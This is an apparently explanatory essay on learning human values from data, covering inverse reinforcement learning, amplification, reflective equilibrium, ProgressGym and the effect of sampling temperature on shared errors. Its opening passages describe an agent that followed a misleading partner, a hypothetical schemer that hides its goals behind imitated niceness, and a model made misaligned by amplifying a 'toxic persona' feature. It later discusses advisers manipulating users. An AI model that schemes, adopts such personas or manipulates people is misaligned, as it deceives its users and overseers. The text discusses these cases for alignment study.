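Imitation can yield conduct without values even when no deceit is involved. In one reinforcement learning experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for visiting spheres in the correct order and gave it a partner to follow that visited them in that order. When they substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and lost more and more points. In training, the agent had earned rewards only for the correct order, but it could earn them just by following.

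Simplicia regards failures like this as training mistakes that developers can find and correct, because a difference in aims has to show up in behaviour under some conditions. She also thinks Doomimir's story assumes a schemer who existed before training and uses its knowledge of nice people as a tool. She says a language model is only the model of nice people, with no separate agent using it. Doomimir answers that this is true "for now". He expects more powerful systems to search for ways to reach goals, and sees no reason why the simulated nice person should supply those goals. He compares this to an employee, whose beliefs about what the boss wants do not take over the employee's brain.

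The analogy shows that a predictor can lack the aims of the people it predicts, but not that any particular AI system does. There is some evidence that simulated characters influence how present assistants behave. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, so it did more than represent the character. But their tests could cover only a limited range of conditions, so Doomimir's worry remains.

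### Working out aims from behaviour

A pure imitator doesn't need to know what people are aiming at. That knowledge matters when a developer wants a system to do better than people, or to act sensibly in a new situation. One natural plan is to work out what people are trying to achieve and have the system pursue it more skilfully.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the formal version of this plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions, and looks for behaviour that scores well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind behaviour that is already optimal.

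Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour never points to a unique reward. If every action earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. Doubling all the rewards does not change which behaviour is optimal. Very different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour. A man who always drives home by the coast road may love the sea, or he may hate the motorway traffic. Ng and Russell's methods narrow the choice by favouring simple rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes one of these methods, which adds a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few situations.

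More data can remove some of this ambiguity. Watching the driver on a day when the motorway is empty would help to show what the driver cares about. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents that choose with a particular form of randomness, and proves that watching one in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about the future, is enough to recover its rewards up to a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that different kinds of data may complement each other. Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together the rewards that a given method could never tell apart, and notes that applications differ in how much of this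 ambiguity they can tolerate.

All of these methods assume something about how people turn their aims into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They represent the missing step as a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and produces behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of a person's rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer knows π perfectly, meaning the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

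Nora, a hypothetical person, regularly faces two choices. When her mother phones, she can answer or ignore the call, and she always answers. When a colleague offers her a cigarette, she can take it or decline, and she always takes it. The four accounts of her below all assign a reward of 0 to ignoring the call and to declining the cigarette.

| Account of Nora | Reward for answering | Reward for taking the cigarette | How she chooses | What an assistant serving her reward would do |
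|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 1 | Picks the higher reward | Put calls through, buy cigarettes |
| Anti-rational | −1 | −1 | Picks the lower reward | Block calls, hide cigarettes |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Answers calls and takes cigarettes, whatever the reward | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Wants to quit | 1 | −1 | Picks the higher reward, except with cigarettes | Put calls through, hide cigarettes |

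All four accounts predict her behaviour perfectly. If Nora is rational, she likes both things she does, and if she is anti-rational, she dislikes both and always chooses what she dislikes. Most people who knew her would probably favour the last account, but her choices don't support it over the others.

Observing Nora in more situations doesn't show which account is right. Whatever she does next, we can assign that action a reward of 1 in the rational account and −1 in the anti-rational account, and add another habit to the account based on habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

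An assistant cannot avoid the problem by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best possible. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

Opposite aims can also explain the same action without anyone being perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably holds weaker cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning pair. Her reward in the second case is exactly the negative of her reward in the first. Looking at how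 Alice reaches her decision might reveal which explanation is true, but only if the observer can correctly interpret her thoughts.

### Why the simplest account is not the right one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would rule out the anti-rational Nora. They measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Here the program has to produce both the planner and the reward function.

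Any correct account has to reproduce Nora's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The account of her as a creature of habit is barely longer than this minimum, because it contains only a list of her choices and a reward of zero. The rational account assigns a reward of 1 to each choice she makes and adds the instruction to pick the option with the highest reward. The anti-rational account adds only two minus signs to the rational one, one for the reward and one for the planner. The account in which she wants to quit also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes.

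A full account of a real person's rationality would be very long, because it would have to specify the strength of hundreds of biases in every situation. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible account is probably much longer than the minimum. They present this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined "sensible".

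Their result about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture. If we start with the Nora who wants to quit and reverse both her rewards and her way of choosing, we get a woman who dislikes her mother's calls, enjoys smoking, and picks the worse option except with cigarettes. She behaves in exactly the same way, and the program that describes her is almost the same length, so we can't distinguish the two women by preferring the simpler program.

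The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible account had a one-letter name, but they would first need to know which account was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, and find that the problem remains. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes the extreme cases but still allows mixtures of them, such as Nora acting from habit in half of all situations and rationally in the rest.

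They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. They describe this as an instance of Hume's problem, but it is narrower than the problem Kim and colleagues raise, which is that even a perfect account of what Nora wants would leave open whether she ought to have it.

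### Knowing which choices are mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats the same difficulty as an engineering problem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and asks how to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This version is "easy" because it removes the limits on data and computing power, but he still considers it wide open.

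Engineers normally improve a model by making it more accurate. But as Christiano writes, "a perfectly accurate model will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than Nora, a system needs a way to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. Greater accuracy doesn't provide one, because a model that treats her smoking as a mistake predicts her behaviour no better than one that treats it as a pleasure.

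Researchers have usually modelled mistakes very simply, for example by assuming that people choose at random but with a bias towards better options. A common version of this assumption sets the probability that Nora takes a cigarette at

1 / (1 + e^(−βv))

where v is how much more she values taking it than declining, and β is how reliably she chooses what she values. If she takes nine cigarettes out of ten and β is 1, then v is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, so she appears to like smoking. If β is −1, v is −2.2 and the fit is equally good. The method gives a definite answer only because its designer assumed that β was positive. If Nora is addicted and would rather stop, that answer is wrong, and recording more cigarettes will only make the program more confident in it.

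Christiano doubts that a realistic model of human imperfections would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He also doesn't expect a neat theory of the brain to help, because the brain is most likely optimising something like reproductive success. He thinks a simple model of people's errors is roughly correct for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational, but he doesn't expect this approach to work for designing a city or running a company. Finding a fair settlement for the two sisters over their late mother's house seems closer to designing a city than to driving.

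### Modest assumptions about rationality

Nobody seriously believes that Nora is anti-rational, so an engineer might simply rule that out. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object, and they hope a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

Some assumptions of this kind already work in simple settings. *Building machines that better understand human goals*, from MIT CSAIL, describes a program that assumes people plan only a few steps ahead. The program can therefore infer what someone intended even when her plan fails, as when she walks up to a refrigerator with full hands and only then realises that she needs them free to open it. Researchers have also modelled people who briefly confuse their goals, such as someone spelling a word with blocks who can't remember whether it is "firey" or "fiery".

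The second of these models chooses from a fixed list of possible goals, so it doesn't address what people might value in the first place. A more ambitious approach is to learn people's mistakes from data too. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, explains that people don't pursue their goals optimally and that nobody knows exactly how they fall short. Shah therefore tried to learn people's goals together with how they depart from rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann call a method of this type a promising first try. It first assumes that a person is roughly rational, then adjusts that assumption to fit systematic errors.

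So the impossibility result applies only when an observer assumes nothing about rationality. A weak assumption about rationality is enough to rule out the anti-rational Nora. But it isn't enough to determine whether Nora enjoys smoking or wants to quit, because in either case she is rational most of the time.

### Values in people's own words

Nora could settle the question herself by writing that she wishes she could stop smoking. Inverse reinforcement learning began with the study of actions, but language models also learn from what people say about their actions.

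Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because writing is also behaviour and the creature of habit might write that sentence only out of habit. But treating the sentence as evidence requires only the modest premise that people usually mean what they say about their own aims. Human text also contains many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and writers record these judgements all the time. A model that learns to predict those judgements has at least part of what Christiano asked for.

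However, people's statements are not fully reliable, because people may hide what they want or say what others expect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, participants sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument about which choice was rational, so a developer would have to decide which of their answers to count. Psychologists have also identified many biases only recently, so earlier writers could not have named them as mistakes.

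Statements of values make the is-ought gap easier to deal with. That someone wrote "cruelty is wrong" is only a fact about that person, but a developer who accepts the sentence itself as a premise can draw moral conclusions from it without breaking Hume's rule. Proposals for inferring values from other values start from such premises.

### How children learn values

Children observe a limited amount of behaviour, hear some explanations, and usually grow up with values that the adults around them recognise. Examples can therefore seem enough to teach values. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so people must rely on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation. One possible source is the similarity between human brains that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

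An optimist can reply that these built-in assumptions must allow for very different values, since the same species produced both Jain monks and the armies of Genghis Khan. If children learn most of their values from their surroundings, perhaps a neural network could too. But the example of those armies also shows that children may learn to admire conquest if the people around them do.

Children don't rely on examples alone, either. Parents praise and correct them according to principles the parents already hold. Kim and colleagues accept that this teaches effectively, but say it doesn't justify the principles. Spizzirri adds that moral development continues for years, while the child deals with other people and the consequences of her actions, and that adults can often see when it is going wrong and intervene.

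Post-training resembles parental correction in some ways, though it is unclear whether a network starts with anything like a child's assumptions about other people. Researchers have found moral distinctions inside base models, which suggests that training on text can partly make up for a lack of them. Children can also grow up to reject what they were taught. Many of the first campaigners against slavery came from societies that accepted it, and they often argued from beliefs about cruelty and fairness that their neighbours already shared.

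## The view that human data can teach how to extend values

Some researchers see another use for human data in cases like that of the first campaigners against slavery. The text may lack the answer to a new moral question but still show how people work out answers, including what makes them doubt a rule and which arguments change their minds. A system that learned this method could apply it to questions no writer had considered.

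Arithmetic shows how this could work. Anyone who has learned long multiplication from a textbook can multiply two thirty-digit numbers whose product nobody has ever written down. Each line of the working is something a person might write, so an imitator can produce it too. A system might likewise reach answer C, the settlement that no one proposed for the two sisters' house, through ordinary steps. But people agree much less on how to reason about right and wrong than on how to multiply.

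### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known philosophical description of moral reasoning is reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls made famous. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one or the other, continuing until her principles and judgements fit together.

The patient on a ventilator is an example. Doctors had long called people dead when their heart and breathing had stopped for good. By that rule, a patient whose brain has permanently stopped functioning is alive as long as the ventilator keeps his heart beating. But surgeons can now replace a failing heart with a mechanical pump, and nobody thinks the recipient is dead, although the recipient's own heart will never beat again. A doctor who thinks about both cases may conclude that death is the permanent loss of brain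 function. This principle fits the pump recipient, but it also implies that the patient on the ventilator is dead, although his skin is warm and he has a pulse. The doctor then has to give up either the principle or her feeling that he is alive.

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, explains that intuitions carry a lot of weight in this process, but other considerations, such as a principle's simplicity, can outweigh them. He adds that philosophers may still differ over which way of fitting everything together to accept.

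### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a very powerful AI a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed with each other.

Small extrapolations are easy. A man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. Working out what a slave-owner would want after a century of learning and argument is much harder. Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to scatter in many directions, which he called spread, and others to contradict themselves, which he called muddle. He wanted the AI to hold back in such cases.

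Human data would supply the model that the AI uses to predict how people would change. The model would have to be accurate even under conditions that no one has lived through. Yudkowsky described what the AI should aim for but did not offer a way to compute it.

### A moral question in amplification

Paul Christiano's amplification proposal relies on a large amount of ordinary thinking instead of a forecast of what wiser people would think. A system learns to imitate a person who can consult many copies of herself. Suppose it imitates Ana, a sensible woman who spends ten minutes on each question. Tom has asked a company to use twenty years of his late wife's private messages to build a chatbot that talks like her. The company asks the system whether to agree.

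In the first round, a copy of Ana receives the question and breaks it into four smaller ones. What would Tom's wife have thought of the idea? Could the friends who wrote to her object? Is such a chatbot likely to help a grieving man? How much do the wishes of the dead count? She sends each question to another copy, who has ten minutes to answer it. The copies reply that the wife was once furious with a sister who read her diary, that her friends never agreed to this, that the chatbot might comfort Tom at first but later keep him from seeing other people, and that the wishes of the dead count for something. The first copy weighs these replies and advises the company to refuse.

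Developers then train a new model to immediately give the answers Ana reaches with four helpers, a step called distillation. In the second round, copies of the new model replace the helpers, so the copy asked about the dead answers as Ana would after consulting four helpers. This copy points out that people keep deathbed promises even when nobody else knows about them, so they don't seem to exist only to reassure the living. It adds that Tom's wife chose what to tell each person. The first copy now answers more carefully, saying that the company may use the letters Tom's wife wrote to him but nothing she wrote to anyone else.

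The first answer took five ten-minute sessions, and the second was equivalent to 21. If training lost nothing, an answer in the tenth round would be equivalent to about 1.4 million sessions, or roughly 27 years of thought without a break. Ana could have done any one of these sessions herself, though never all of them. In this way, amplification is supposed to turn examples of ordinary judgement into judgement better than any person's.

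Whether it can do so depends on whether moral questions can be divided in this way. Christiano and two colleagues tested the training procedure in 2018 on puzzles such as finding the shortest route through a network, with a simple program in Ana's place to break up the questions. The system learned to solve the puzzles, but they divide neatly into parts, and Tom's question may not. Someone who had known the couple for years might see at once that the chatbot would be a humiliation, yet be unable to divide that impression into questions a stranger could answer in ten minutes. The copies also share Ana's blind spots, so consulting more of them does not help with a consideration none of them would think of.

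### Philosophy as generalisation

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI systems will have to extend human values whether or not anyone designs a procedure for it. Machine-learning researchers call a case out of distribution when it is unlike those in the training data. He argues that philosophers deal with the same problem. People's judgements about honesty or death, like training data, cover a limited range of familiar cases, and people use philosophy to decide what to say about the rest.

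His main example is manipulation. Most people would condemn brainwashing, but they disagree about milder influences, such as an emotional speech. Suppose an AI adviser can predict how a user will respond to each possible wording of its advice. It has to choose some wording, and no parent, teacher or advertiser has ever had that much control over a listener. The adviser can't always ask the user which wordings are fair, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or too urgent. The user's answer may also depend on how the adviser asks, so choosing how to ask raises the same problem.

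Carlsmith wants such a system to reason in ways people would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy". He avoids the word "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, there may be no single right way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, yet people may still care that an AI extends them in a human way. Teaching an AI to do this could be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics.

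He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, since a superintelligence would know how people extend their concepts. He is more worried about whether they will be disposed to use it when they act. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an actress illustrates the same worry, because she can predict what a drunk would say without being inclined to drink.

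Carlsmith suggests that developers start with imitation, by collecting the best human examples of philosophical reasoning, preferably from people who had to apply a principle to a new case in their own lives rather than from academic papers. Because people can often recognise good reasoning that they could not have produced, developers could also use human evaluation, then look for ways to evaluate reasoning that is beyond even the best human judges. He would also let models reflect on their values in a contained setting and study the conclusions they reach.

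He doesn't think anyone has to settle the major philosophical questions first. It takes little philosophy to condemn an AI that kills people or lies about its motives, so developers could begin with systems that avoid such behaviour and use them to work on the subtler problems. Manipulation is an exception that can't be left until later, because those early systems will already be able to manipulate the people they are helping.

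### Inferring values from other values

Some extensions of human values are much easier. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) says he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He has never met the man or seen him near a scorpion, but he can assume that the cousin values his health and that a scorpion threatens it.

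De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting such values the value generalisation problem. Even if a system could interpret everything that people do, it would never see them react to most of the outcomes they care about, including technologies and disasters that do not exist yet. Music services predict what a listener will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but that method needs precedents. He argues that people's values are easier to predict than a long list of them suggests, because many depend on others. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

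V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The sum covers the other outcomes x that o makes more or less likely. Impact is the expected value of x if o happens minus its expected value if o does not, based on the person's own beliefs about the probabilities.

De Font-Reaulx's example is a woman called Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and thinks the vaccination would reduce her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. The vaccination would raise her expected value from −10 to −4, an impact of 6. If she values the sore arm it would give her at −1, the vaccination is worth 5 to her. If she believed she was already immune, its impact would be 0 and it would be worth −1. A system that has learned Miriam's values and beliefs about flu can therefore predict what she will think of a vaccine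 that nobody has offered her.

He argues that inverse reinforcement learning has obscured this structure. A program that watches Miriam get vaccinated may infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, when she actually wants to avoid flu. It would then have no basis for predicting how she would respond to a better way of avoiding it.

The proposal works best when people have to choose new means to familiar ends. It can explain why nearly everyone would oppose an unprecedented catastrophe, which would destroy most of what they already value. It is less useful for the patient on the ventilator, because his doctors agree that life is valuable but disagree about whether he is alive. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because he thinks it is harmless. Yudkowsky's approach favours what the smoker would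 want if he knew the truth, but an assistant that follows it will sometimes have to refuse what a person asks for.

### No answer key

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's aims, argues in essays from 2026 that values have no ground truth comparable to whether a multiplication is correct or a bridge stands. A system that predicts events can compare its predictions with what happens, and can even abandon the concept of money if it predicts better without it. A system that extends values has no such test, and people would not want it to drop a concept like "human" because the concept no longer helped it predict.

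Carlsmith makes a similar point about ethics. Forecasters can practise on questions that will resolve next month, and engineers can test a safety argument where little is at stake, but moral philosophers never get such feedback. They can observe that opinion has changed or that people have come to agree, but neither shows that the new opinion is right.

Armstrong also doubts that human writing contains the whole method. He says that people in a new situation first notice that it is unusual, then work out which concepts are relevant, and only then weigh them to reach a verdict. Language models are good at the weighing, which people do in words. But people do much of the first two steps without putting them into words, as studies of experts have found, so transcripts of careful moral reasoning would leave that part out. He thinks such transcripts could help a system that already generalised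 well, but could not give a system that ability.

The concepts used to describe a situation can decide how it is judged. Someone can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, by leaving out the most important facts. Armstrong tested Claude Fable 5 on this by adapting the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. In his version, a man grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be human. The model identified the resemblance to the story but still defended the fellow as a human being, without raising the possibility that he was a chicken.

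This is weak evidence about language models in particular, since Armstrong wrote the passage to mislead and many human readers would also picture a person. Unlike Diogenes's audience, readers can't see the chicken. But the example shows how an assistant that knows a situation only from someone's description can reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Armstrong plans to build the ability to generalise values into AI systems explicitly. He hopes a good theory of generalisation would let researchers test, and partly prove, that a system extends human values at least as well as any person would. Human performance would be the standard because there is no list of correct answers to check against. He admits the research is risky, because a method for extending values would probably also help a system extend its other concepts and so make it more capable.

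### Nine centuries of moral change

History might offer a partial substitute for known correct answers when researchers test a method for extending values. People in 1700 didn't know what their descendants would think of slavery, but we do. Researchers could apply the method to the writing of one century and compare its conclusions with the values of the next.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests based on this idea. They worry that systems trained on present-day opinion will reinforce its mistakes, and they want training methods that learn how moral views change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. For each of nine centuries, they further trained the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in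 for people of the past. They measured each model's values by asking it 5,104 questions and reducing its answers to 19 numbers, which cover, for example, how it chooses between conflicting moral rules.

A separate AI model then learns from the stand-in for each century in turn. The PG-Follow test measures how well the AI keeps up with the current century, and PG-Predict measures how close its values come to those of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the researchers also train the stand-in on the AI's output, and the score shows whether the simulated people still move towards the values that real people later adopted.

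Qiu and colleagues compared retraining the AI on each century's preferences with two ways of projecting the trend forward. Suppose that approval of some practice falls from 90% to 80% and then to 60% over three centuries. A straight line through the last two figures predicts 40% for the next century, while a curve that allows for the accelerating fall predicts 30%. The researchers tried each approach with two standard training methods. RLHF trains a separate model to score answers as raters would, then rewards the AI for high scores. DPO trains the AI directly on the raters' choices. The table gives the best score for each combination (higher is better).

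| Approach | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO | PG-Coevolve, RLHF | PG-Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain each century | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| Project a straight line | 27.2 | 31.3 | Failed | 36.5 |
| Project a curve | 29.5 | 30.1 | Failed | 39.0 |

The failures occurred because training left the model unable to follow instructions. Projecting a curve gave the best result in two columns and plain retraining did in the other two. Projecting a straight line was never best. So explicit forecasting had no consistent advantage, even at predicting the future. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

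The stand-ins are also imperfect. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any thirteenth-century text, and the researchers found that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Nearly all the text is in English, so the tests cover roughly one history of moral change. More fundamentally, the researchers deliberately avoided deciding which changes were improvements, but the scoring still rewards later values as if they were better. A system that correctly predicted a return to duelling would score well for agreeing with it.

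One of the project's leaders has since studied how AI might interfere with moral change itself. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of N members, consisting of one AI adviser and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The users combine their own evidence with the adviser's opinion, and the adviser learns its opinion from the users. Each user therefore hears her own belief repeated back and mistakes it for independent confirmation. If the adviser gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's a weight of λ₂, then the group is certain to settle on a false value whenever

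(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens as soon as both weights exceed 0.1. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth.

The researchers also used copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an adviser that had been given all their opinions. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two camps and held almost the same view after 200 rounds. Some of this agreement may have arisen because every participant was the same model. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose over time. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in. If the effect is real, however, future text will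 be a poorer guide to how people change their minds, because AI systems will have influenced the people who write it.

### The order of reflection and disagreement about method

Even a system that reflected exactly as people do might reach different conclusions from different starting points. Suppose Maya first considers a child drowning in a pond. She decides that she must wade in, though it will ruin her shoes, and adopts the principle that people must prevent great harm when they would lose little by doing so. When a charity later asks her for the price of a pair of shoes to save a child abroad, she concludes that she has to pay. If the charity had asked first, she might have decided that she was free to refuse, and adopted the principle that people may spend their money as they like. When she later considered the pond, she would have added an exception for emergencies in front of her.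 Her principles and judgements fit together in either order, but she gives to the charity only if she considers the pond first.

One reply is that the system could reflect in many different orders and act only on the conclusions common to all of them, much as Yudkowsky's AI would hold back where its extrapolations diverge. Both Mayas save the drowning child, so the system could rely on that. But this approach gives no guidance on the donation, and people most need help with questions like that one. Carlsmith answers that nobody has to know where reflection will end. He says that people have always had to take the next few steps well without seeing the whole path, and that advanced AI doesn't change this. The danger is greatest when an early step is hard to reverse, and he mentions decisions about settling space as a possible case.

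People also disagree about the method. Some families reject the idea of brain death because their religion defines death differently, and they don't think a philosopher's intuitions about mechanical hearts could outweigh their religion's teaching. A system that learned to reason from the writing of doctors and philosophers would already have adopted one side's method. Carlsmith acknowledges the question "whose version of philosophy?" and compares it to the familiar question of whose values an AI should have. He means his argument to apply whichever person or group directs the system, so he leaves that choice to them.

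Some alignment researchers think that the method is less peculiar to humans than this suggests. Any system with several values will meet situations in which they conflict or give no guidance. It then has a reason to look for a principle that settles the new cases without changing its judgments about the old ones, which is roughly what moral philosophers do. Others reply that people have instincts for following norms and for challenging them, and that a system without these might extend its values badly without noticing. Even if the method is widespread, its results depend on the values it starts with, so a system that cared only about paperclips could reflect for a very long time and only refine its views about paperclips.

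### Whether an imitator can keep learning

Moral change has often taken generations, with each new idea building on earlier ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. Someone who explains a subject to a language model in one conversation usually has to explain it again in the next.

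In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation cannot supply this ability. He imagines an ordinary language model learning to imitate another program as that program teaches itself the video game Breakout, starting with random moves and improving over a million steps. Developers then fix the model's parameters and let it play. Byrnes accepts that the model could copy the skill it has seen, but he doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than the program ever did. The program improved by repeatedly changing its own parameters, with each change building on the last, while the model's parameters no longer change.

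By the same reasoning, a model might be able to imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. Byrnes doesn't think it could imitate Joe spending years building a new field. He says that human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for a hundred years would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, and he doubts that language models could do the same. If he is right, a model might be able to imitate Ana reflecting on morality for an afternoon, but not for a century.

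His critics answer that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it again later, so it isn't limited to what it can think of at once. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which a model trained on text without any linear algebra is given a textbook on the subject. Understanding each chapter depends on having absorbed the earlier ones. A student absorbs them over several weeks as her brain changes, but the model has to make sense of the whole book afresh each time it produces a word, and its own notes only add to the text it has to process. The critics think that further training could teach a model to write notes that it can absorb quickly. Byrnes knows of nobody who has run the experiment.

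Developers could instead retrain the model regularly on its own conclusions. Byrnes agrees that this would be real continual learning, though no longer imitation, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could develop useful new concepts. Amplification depends on a similar step, called distillation, which changes the model's parameters after every round so that the next copies of Ana don't have to rediscover what the last ones learned. If Byrnes is right, amplification should stall when Ana's helpers need ideas that no person has had. Reinforcement learning is another way for a system to keep learning, but the system might lose the values it learned from people.

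A defender of human data can also reply that much moral progress doesn't require new concepts. Campaigners against slavery mostly applied familiar ideas to people their neighbours had left out. Byrnes agrees that a model can combine ideas it already has in new ways. His objection is stronger against plans that depend on centuries of simulated reflection. One of his critics, who is more hopeful about imitating human learning, also questions these plans because nobody has ever lived for a thousand years, so it isn't clear what an accurate imitation of a person would do after thinking for that long.

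## Whether imitation copies, averages out or amplifies human error

An imitator that learns nothing after training can still outperform the people it copied, because it copied many of them at once. If their good decisions agree and their mistakes differ, the mistakes can cancel out. How much it gains depends on which mistakes people share and on how developers turn its probabilities into answers.

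### Votes and shared errors

Suppose three judges each decide whether a witness is lying, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right in 78.4%. With eleven such judges, the majority is right in 92.2% of cases, and with 101 it is hardly ever wrong. The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument in 1785. By the same reasoning, adding judges makes the majority less accurate if each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right in 35.2% of cases with three judges and 24.7% with eleven.

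The calculation changes if the judges share an error. Suppose all of them believe that liars avoid eye contact, and in one case in five this belief leads every judge to the same wrong answer. In the remaining cases, each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%. A majority of three now gets 76.6% right, and no panel, however large, can do better than 80%.

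Some moral failings are independent, like losing one's temper, which people do on different days and over different things. Others are shared, like the belief about eye contact. Whole generations of writers, for example, admired duelling.

### Sampling temperature

Lowering the temperature, a common setting for language models, has much the same effect as taking a vote. When a model writes, the sampling software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It first adjusts them by raising each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token more, and near zero the software almost always chooses it.

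Suppose 60% of the writers in the training text express a certain prejudice when a subject comes up, 40% reject it, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power and then rescales them to sum to 1. Since 0.6⁴ is 0.1296 and 0.4⁴ is 0.0256, the probability of the prejudiced answer rises to 0.1296/0.1552, or about 84%.

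| Temperature | Prejudiced answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

The same setting would help in the case of the nurse who loses patience late in her shift. If nurses in the text are patient 90% of the time, a low temperature makes the model patient nearly always, which is more often than they are. But the model's probabilities depend on the preceding text. If the prompt says that the nurse is in the eleventh hour of her shift, and 60% of nurses in that situation lose patience, a low temperature makes the model lose patience more often than they do.

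Lowering the temperature also favors the most common wording, even when most writers hold a different opinion. Suppose 60% of writers reject a prejudice in three equally common ways that begin with different words, while the prejudiced 40% all begin with the same word. A temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power, so the three objections have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0048, against 0.0256 for the prejudice. The minority's view then appears in 84% of answers because its holders all start with the same word.

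### Chess players rated 1000

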